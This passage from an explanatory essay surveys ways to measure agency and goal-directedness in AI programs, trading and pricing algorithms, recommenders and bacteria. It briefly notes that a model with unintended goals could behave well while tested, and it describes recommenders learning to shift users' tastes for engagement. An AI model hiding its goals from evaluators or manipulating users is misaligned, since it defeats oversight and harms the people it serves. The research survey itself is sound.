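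Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to predict and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For the mouse, cheese might be worth +1 and no cheese −1.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its level of skill.
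3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score of a uniformly random guess.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal, from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. (Negative values describe a system that avoids the goal.) With n options, the score is:

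```
MEG = max over β of the average of [ log P_β(choice) - log(1/n) ]
```

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 90% of the time. The best-fitting policy also gives that choice a probability of 0.9. The policy's average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. A random guess between two options scores −1. The difference is 0.53 bits, compared with 0 for a mouse that chooses at random and 1 for one that always goes to the cheese.

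MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the same mouse scores 0.37 out of a maximum of 0.69. The mouse in their example goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese. The researchers note that they could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

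The score also depends on which outcome one measures. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes right, whatever it sees, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and a full bit for the goal of being on the right. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A low score doesn't rule out goal-directedness either, because the system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

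"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a path along a cliff in a small grid world. The best possible policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the target grew from one square to four. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it. When the researchers had a program search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the full target did.

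### Does the answer depend on the observer?

All three methods require someone to choose what to compare, change or measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take a standard account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that one can't establish any of them without a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
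- An agent is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues concede that whether their procedure finds a decision depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- An agent has a goal. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees seems to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock that of rolling downhill. Something has to rule out the meaningless goals, because behaviour alone doesn't. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with anything a system does.
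- An agent adapts. A policy that gives a different action for each input looks adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a change in the policy itself counts. The refund assistant's cents and dollars raised the same problem.

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have not defined a frame mathematically or proved their conclusion formally.

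One can accept most of this without agreeing with Abel and colleagues that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, but everyone who measures a car's speed against the road should get the same number. Frames can also be better or worse, and Abel and colleagues mention that one could select them by how well they predict or explain, an idea they take from Dennett. Assuming that version D has the goal of resolving a complaint helps us predict which tool it will use next. We learn nothing new about what a rock will do by assuming that its goal is to convince everyone it is a rock.

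The purpose of the question can determine where to draw the system's boundary. If the shop wants to know what can pay out money, the boundary has to include the scaffold and the payment tool as well as the language model.

This reply works better for clear cases than for borderline ones. The two kinds of description predict a thermostat's behavior about equally well, so we can't choose between them by predictive power. But the argument from frames doesn't show that sensible frames also lead to different conclusions about systems like Claude Code. That would require a frame that people have a reason to use and in which Claude Code has no goal.

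### Experiments on language models

A language model that fails at a task might lack the ability, or it might have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and calculate it as:

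```
GD = (actual result - random result) / (result at full ability - random result)
```

A score of 1 means the model used all of its relevant ability, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate required several. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had estimated every height that accurately and picked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

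As an example with invented numbers, suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation gives 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which mostly requires thought. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

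In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their results were uncertain enough that they might have been using their full ability. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model rather than just about one task.

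These results cover only models from early 2025. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies. The formula also assumes that the separate exercises cover every skill the full task needs. If combining the steps is itself a skill and a model lacks it, its poor performance will look like a lack of effort.

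In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square, one step at a time with the whole grid in view. The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

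The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without the key.

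An observer might explain this as a second goal of collecting keys, or as a mistake about what the task required. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and also predicted some of the model's later moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this internal map. A wrong move on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the grid as the model represents it, yet it would count against the model in a purely behavioural test.

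Arghal and colleagues give another reason to look inside a model. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could behave well during a test because that serves those goals, and a behavioural score can't distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. But finding a map and a plan inside a model doesn't by itself show what the model would do with a different goal, and this experiment covers one fairly small model in one kind of puzzle.

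### What a tester has to know

Someone outside the company that built a system usually lacks at least part of what each method requires.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A weighted list of possible goals and mechanical rules, and enough knowledge of the environment to work out what a goal-seeker would do |
| Kenton and colleagues | The power to change what the system's actions do and let it learn of the change, and for a fixed policy, access to the process that produced it |
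| MacDermott and colleagues | The ability to run other policies in the same environment, and a good guess about which outcomes matter to the system |
| Everitt and colleagues | A task with a numerical score, and a separate measurement of each skill it requires |
| Arghal and colleagues | The model's internal activity, and the correct facts for training the probes |

The block tasks are the easiest for an outsider to run, since they don't require access to a model's internals. But they test a model in a world the researchers built, and a finished product may have other tools and instructions that the outsider can't see or change.

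Ordinary use reveals even less. If a customer returns a faulty $40 kettle after a week, versions C and D of the refund assistant both pay her $40, and nothing in her messages or bank statement shows which one she dealt with.

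## Were trading programs, recommenders and other older algorithms agents?

Programs were setting prices, trading shares and ranking videos years before anyone attached tools to a language model. Outsiders can sometimes work out what such a program does from its behaviour. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out what two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs were doing, using only the prices they posted.

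### Two formulas and a book about flies

A member of Eisen's lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new ones cost well over a million dollars each. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Starting from one of the prices he recorded for bordeebook, the next cycle goes like this:

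```
profnath:    0.9983   × $3,536,675.57 = $3,530,663
bordeebook:  1.270589 × $3,530,663    = $4,486,022
```

Each daily cycle multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it doubles roughly every three days. Eight cycles raised bordeebook's price from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. At 26.8% a day, bordeebook's price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to $23 million.

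Neither formula produces the spiral by itself. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product of the two factors would have been slightly below 1, and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy one from its rival if a customer ordered, which would explain the markup. Those were the sellers' goals, and the programs contained only the multiplication.

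Franklin and Graesser's definition arguably makes both programs agents, since each acts repeatedly and changes the price it will read the next day. Under the intentional stance they are not agents, because the pricing formula is a simpler and more accurate way to predict what they do than attributing goals to them. The formula predicted the price to the fifth significant digit, while anyone who assumed that the programs wanted to sell a book would have expected them to stop raising it long before $1 million.

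### The sell algorithm in the flash crash

A different fixed rule contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators of futures and shares, published their account in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

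At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the sale.

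Suppose 30,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The program then tries to sell 2,700, or 5,400 if trading doubles. This makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon, high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program sped up as trading increased, even though real demand was drying up. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, using human traders and programs that took account of price.

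The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's safeguard then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and its price began to recover. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51, by which time the price was rising quickly. Some individual shares kept falling after the pause because many trading firms had withdrawn from the market. In the minutes before 3 p.m., some shares traded for as little as a penny and others for as much as $100,000.

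Accounts differ on how much of the crash this program caused. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe. The exchange said the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market through large orders that he planned to cancel.

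The program met several criteria of agency. It had a target to reach and worked without anyone approving each order. Its own sales also counted towards the volume it measured next, which satisfies Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it later senses. But it couldn't slow down when each further sale fetched less money, because price wasn't among its inputs. In Anthropic's terms it was closer to a workflow, because its developers had fixed the rule in advance. Its effect on the market came from the size of the order and from how other traders reacted, neither of which required the program to have much agency.

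### Sellers that learned to charge more

A programmer can also let the program learn its pricing rule. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

In the two-seller version, each seller chooses one of 15 prices in every round. Its program sees only the two prices from the round before, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it could charge, the program stores an estimate of its long-run profit, 3,375 numbers in all. After each round, it updates one of them:

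```
new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate
             + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the new situation)
```

At first the program often picks prices at random. It does so less and less, until it always charges the price with the highest estimate. The sellers can't exchange messages, and the code contains no reference to cooperation.

An item costs a seller 1.00. If the two sellers competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist controlling both would charge about 1.93. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, and the average price settled at about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found that high prices also emerged with more than two sellers and when sellers had unequal costs.

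They explained the result as collusion backed by threats. When they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. If a seller expects to be punished this way, undercutting doesn't pay.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern but doubted the explanation. They switched off learning and forced one seller to *raise* its price. The rival also cut its price in this case, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, although there was no undercut to punish. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two tables of estimates led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every starting point. The return to high prices after an undercut is therefore weak evidence of a threat. They also calculated the best way to exploit each rival, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs had never found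 this strategy.

This matters for whether the finished programs have a goal. Someone who treats them as profit-seekers making credible threats mispredicts how they respond to a price rise and overestimates their foresight. But profit did shape their training, which would have produced different tables in a different market. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the program together with its training has more agency than the program alone, as with the thermostat and its designers.

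The experiment also differs from real shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning is also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares the million or so rounds that the programs needed with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take about 114 years.

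A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival it had never trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way towards the monopoly price. Pairs that kept learning could coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands more rounds, which would take years at one price change an hour.

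These objections apply more to Q-learning than to the general worry. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs can also end up charging too much, without learning any threats. These programs estimate demand from a faulty model and then choose the best price for that estimate.

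### AlphaGo and driverless cars

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can much more clearly be said to have a goal. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look many moves ahead. It chose moves by the chance of winning rather than by the margin, so it would give up points to make a narrow win safer. An opponent could make better sense of those moves by assuming that AlphaGo wanted to win than by assuming that it wanted as much territory as possible.

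AlphaGo's sensing and acting formed a loop, because each move changed the position it had to deal with next. But it could only choose one of the board's 361 points, pass or resign, and a member of the DeepMind team placed the stones for it. Its goal came from training and was fixed afterwards. If the organisers had announced that the player with *less* territory would win, AlphaGo's networks would have kept rating positions by the old rule until someone retrained them.

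Driverless cars act in a far less orderly environment. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades vehicles from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt this scale to measure the autonomy of AI agents. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs level 4 robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within certain areas and conditions. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car decides on the route, the lane and when to brake for a cyclist.

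A robotaxi makes thousands of decisions without anyone's approval, any of which could injure someone, while a coding assistant may have to ask before it edits a file. But people can ask the coding assistant to do a much wider range of things.

Neither system is an "AI agent" in the working sense, which requires a language model that uses tools. That is a choice about how to use the term and doesn't imply that they have little agency. Both easily fit Franklin and Graesser's definition. Requiring agents to be general would exclude both systems, but it would also exclude most animals.

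### Recommenders and the incentive to change people

A recommender is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as a system that learns from past clicks, ratings and purchases to predict what each user will like, and outputs a ranked list. When it produces a single list, it looks like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, which takes in data, outputs a result and stops. But the list affects what the user clicks on, and the company retrains the system on those clicks. Over months, the recommender and its retraining form a loop, with the users as part of the environment.

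What the system learns in this loop depends on the period over which its training counts success. Suppose that a user watches 50% of the nature films that a site suggests but only 30% of the celebrity gossip. After ten suggestions of gossip, the user acquires a taste for it and watches 80%. Over 100 suggestions, the two strategies give:

```
Nature films only:  100 × 0.5            = 50 views
Gossip only:        10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8  = 75 views
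```

A recommender rewarded in training only for the next view will suggest nature films. If it is rewarded for total views and can learn how tastes change, it will suggest gossip. Nobody has to program it to change the user's tastes, because doing so gets more views.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding only the next view may not be enough to avoid the problem. They gave learning programs a repeated choice between an option with more immediate reward and one that improved the next round. Programs trained only on immediate reward should take the first option. But some came to choose the second when an outer training process compared many programs over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. The outer process had introduced the incentive, even though each program's own objective was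 unchanged. Moving programs between environments during training reduced the effect, because a program then no longer benefited from changes it had caused.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model of how people's preferences change in response to what they see, and used it to estimate how a new recommender would affect users' preferences before it was deployed. In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted preferences in ways that made users easier to satisfy. This effect was smaller when they penalized recommenders for moving preferences too far from where they would otherwise have ended up, and the penalized recommenders still produced engagement.

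Both experiments used simulations, so they show that the incentive can arise and that a system can learn to act on it, but not that any commercial recommender has done so. Field experiments mostly don't test for this. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but the polarisation of their political attitudes didn't change significantly over three months. This suggests that ranking increases engagement, at least on those platforms. The study can't rule out slower changes or changes in other tastes, and it doesn't show what the ranking system had learned to aim for.

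A recommender can also change people without an incentive to do so. Someone who sees a lot of gossip because it was popular that week may still acquire a taste for it. One way to tell the difference, based on Kenton and colleagues' method, is to break the link between what users see and what they later like, retrain the system, and check whether it still recommends gossip. If it stops, it had been recommending gossip because of the effect on users' tastes. This test is easy to run with simulated users, but no company can hold real people's tastes fixed.

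### Recommenders built around language models

Adding a language model to a recommender doesn't automatically make it an agent. Lin and colleagues say many such systems only respond to a prompt, and they reserve "agentic" for those that can also plan, use tools and keep a memory. Their scale runs from L0, a passive ranker, to L6, a hypothetical society of agents. They found about 30 papers on agentic recommenders from 2024 and about 90 from 2025, though many of the systems still end by showing the user a list of recommendations.

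Someone might ask for a week's holiday by the sea for under $900. A classical recommender would rank hotels by what similar customers had booked. An agentic one could ask about dates, search for flights, find that the cheapest hotel is an hour from the beach, and revise the plan. It could also make the booking if the developer allows it. It is an AI agent in the working sense because it chooses its own next steps and acts through tools.

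The user now states a goal in words, whereas a classical recommender has to infer one from clicks. But if the company also trains the system on bookings or time spent, the system can acquire a second goal that the user never stated. It also has more ways to pursue that goal, because it can choose which questions to ask and how to describe each hotel, and it may retain information about the user from one holiday to the next.

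## What do the simplest living things show about agency?

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, reliably finds its way to sugar, though nobody trained or programmed it. Many philosophers and biologists treat this as the simplest clear case of agency. AlphaGo, by contrast, got its goal from its training, and a recommender gets its goal from training or from the company that runs it.

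### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. When they turn counter-clockwise, the cell "runs" in a roughly straight line. When they turn clockwise, it "tumbles" and ends up facing a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer towards food. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) explain in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* that its signalling system instead compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with the past one. The cell tends to keep running if the concentration is rising and to tumble if it isn't. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis.

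Suppose that runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds on average, runs away from it last 1 second, and the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second:

```
Towards the sugar:  1.5 × 20 = 30 micrometres
Away from it:       1.0 × 20 = 20 micrometres
Net gain:           10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds
```

The cell drifts towards the sugar at about 4 micrometres a second, even though it picks every direction at random.

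The comparison requires a memory, which in *E. coli* is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface bind the sugar, which quickly suppresses tumbling. Over the next few seconds, enzymes cancel this effect by attaching tags called methyl groups to the receptors. The binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while the tags reflect the concentration a moment ago. If the concentration stays the same, the two balance and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. This lets the cell swim towards food whether the sugar around it is scarce or plentiful.

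Unlike *E. coli*, a thermostat needs no memory, because it compares the temperature with a fixed setting, but an engineer could easily add one. A more important difference is that a thermostat isn't harmed when it stops working and the house gets cold, whereas *E. coli* can't replace its worn-out parts if it stops finding food, and eventually it falls apart.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

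Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, built a definition on this difference. They reviewed earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and found that all involve a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They turned this description into three conditions.

**Individuality** means that a system produces its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than having an observer define it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. A cell doesn't need one because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

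Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The bacterium depends on sugar, but the sugar is not part of it because the sugar doesn't depend on the bacterium. This definition offers an answer to Abel and colleagues, who hold that any boundary around an agent is a choice. The answer is incomplete, though, because Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that keep depending on the agent, such as a beaver's dam, are part of it.

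**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system is a source of the interaction. One might say that the source is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One might instead look for the side whose changes come first and predict the other's. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, and only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement, which is that the system sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

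```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)     how the system changes
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)     how the environment changes
Δp    = H_T(S)        how the system alters a condition p, one of those in Q
```

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike. The third depends on the system alone and holds only for a limited time, T. For the diver, T is the moment of the jump, which replaces solid ground with free fall.

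**Normativity** means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A cell can fail because some conditions keep its chemistry going and others stop it, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it isn't directed at anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases:

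| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

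A thermostat fails on individuality and normativity, since other people build it, repair it and choose its setting.

### Can metabolism steer a bacterium?

The last row of the table specifies a bacterium "whose metabolism guides its swimming" because of a 1969 result about *E. coli*. The biologist Julius Adler showed that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolize and ignores some that it can. This suggested that the cell's metabolism builds the swimming machinery but doesn't influence it from moment to moment. If so, *E. coli* responds to sugar much as a thermostat responds to heat, and its needs play no part in the response.

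Other researchers later found that *E. coli* does swim towards glycerol, one of the nutrients Adler had reported it ignored. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractive chemical stopped the attraction to that chemical but not to others.

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much metabolism could do with no sensors for food at all. Each of their simulated bacteria contained a catalyst that used energy and raw material from the surroundings to make more of itself, and that broke down over time. The more catalyst a bacterium contained, the more often it tumbled. A starving bacterium therefore wandered about, while a well-fed one tumbled on the spot. They placed 100 of these bacteria on a square field and varied what was on it:

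- With food concentrated in one place, the bacteria gathered there.
- When a second kind of food was available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were.
- With different foods in two corners, they gathered in both. After the researchers added a substance that made one food unusable, they left that corner but still gathered in the other.
- They moved away from a toxin that interfered with their metabolism, although nothing in them could detect it.
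- One food was useless without an ingredient found only on the far side of the field. It attracted only those bacteria that had already picked up the ingredient.

When the researchers combined two resource gradients with a patch of toxin, the bacteria collected where the mixture as a whole best supported their metabolism. A bacterium with one sensor per chemical would need extra machinery to weigh the signals against each other, but here the metabolism itself combined the chemicals' effects.

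Egbert and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, not an account of how real bacteria work. They chose its constants by hand to produce the effects that interested them, the food never ran out, and swimming used no energy. They also found that the bacteria could find food without a catalyst that produced more of itself, since a simpler reaction would have given much of the same behaviour. A robot that wanders when its battery is low and stops when it is charging well could presumably do something similar. The simulations show that a system's own condition can guide its behaviour, but we can't infer from such behaviour that the system maintains itself.

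*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) describes a later model in which responding only to the environment fails to prolong survival in some situations, and responding only to metabolism fails in others. A simple switch between the two can be enough to combine them, and experiments suggest that *E. coli* has both mechanisms.

### Other places to draw the line

The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), also finds agency in very simple organisms, but he requires less. He counts behaviour as primitive agency if the whole organism produces it in a coordinated way and it serves the organism's needs. His example is a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the hairs on its surface. Burge doesn't require the paramecium to perceive or represent anything, or its metabolism to steer it.

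The psychologist Michael Tomasello places the start of agency much later in evolution. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he counts an animal as an agent only if it pursues a goal flexibly, checks whether it has reached that goal and decides what to do next. He distinguishes four stages of agency, using lizards, squirrels, great apes and humans as models. By his standard, a nematode worm, which has about 300 nerve cells, reacts too directly to stimuli to qualify, so *E. coli* would not either.

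The biologist Michael Levin treats agency as a continuum with no starting point. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he places systems along it according to which methods best predict and control them. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, but a thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin also compares systems by how far their goals reach in space and time. A bacterium's goals are limited to its immediate surroundings and a short period, while a person may care about another continent in the next century.

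This has an advantage over arguing from intuition because experiments can determine a system's position. But it includes thermostats, so it can't explain what a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent with a goal makes sense only if its parts work towards the same end. Some genes break this condition by spreading to more than their usual share of offspring at the expense of the rest of the organism. Okasha has also pointed out that "agent" in biology can mean anything from something that merely acts to something with beliefs and desires, so evidence that bacteria are agents in the weakest sense doesn't show that they are agents in a stronger one.

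### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that a language model fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the asymmetry condition.

The model doesn't meet the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't contribute to its upkeep. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, since the weights are a fixed set of operations, the text passing through them changes with every request, and the hardware works the same way whatever it runs. The model doesn't meet the normativity condition either, because its developers chose the error measure it was trained to reduce, and nothing is at stake for it when it gets an answer wrong.

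Asymmetry requires a system to be the source of its interactions, but a model on its own responds only when prompted. With tools, memory and a loop, it can partly determine its next input, as version D of the refund assistant did by choosing its own lookups. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions bring a system closer to asymmetry, but they hold that it still isn't a genuine agent because it lacks individuality and norms of its own. They call language models "interlocutor automata", machines that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks with a purpose that comes from people.

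One weak piece of their evidence is the claim that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. A coding agent corrects itself without a new message from the user when it runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another edit. They could reply that the failed test counts as a failure only because the programmer wants it to pass. That is a better argument, but it is about where the standard comes from rather than what the system can do.

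These conditions don't exclude machines in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a self-sustaining network could consist of habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. If an AI agent paid for its servers out of its own earnings, its actions would help keep it running, as the bacterium's do. It might still not meet the individuality condition, because people would repair the machines and its files would not decay if it stopped working.

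### Agency without metabolism

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) tries to explain goals in terms of learning. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought. For example, a bird has an internal state that occurs when it sees a red pellet. As the bird learns to eat the pellets, this state comes to cause pecking because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske requires learning partly because plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents.

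Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also meets these requirements. It learns to output the label "panda" because certain internal patterns go with pictures of pandas. But its label has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training corrects each label separately, so it can't learn to do one thing in order to make another possible.

A program trained by reinforcement learning can give up some reward now to get more later. For example, a recommender rewarded for total views may suggest gossip that gets fewer views at first, because this leads to more views later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes such a program an agent. His *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) goes further, arguing that programs that search ahead using a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

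By this test, a language model trained only to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, because training corrects each prediction against a fixed text. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks could then make it an agent, because an early search in such a task can be worth making for what it allows later.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces a single test for agency with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Bacteria have a minimal degree of the first three. A chatbot without tools lacks autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and it lacks efficacy because a person has to act on its text. *E. coli* therefore ranks above it on those two dimensions. Giving the chatbot a payment tool increases its efficacy without changing how it was made.

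Dung argues that a definition of agency shouldn't exclude AI in advance. If it did, it couldn't describe how AI systems differ from one another, and it would imply that a machine that functioned exactly like a person was not an agent. This is a good reason not to require a living body, but less clearly a reason to drop the requirement of self-maintenance, which a machine might one day meet.

Under some definitions, an AI system has a better claim to agency than a bacterium. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. AlphaGo's search seems to do this, whereas *E. coli* only compares the present with the past.

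### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Biologists can measure how much metabolism influences a bacterium's swimming. Researchers can test whether a trained model gives up an immediate reward for a later one, or whether it predicts the results of its actions before choosing.

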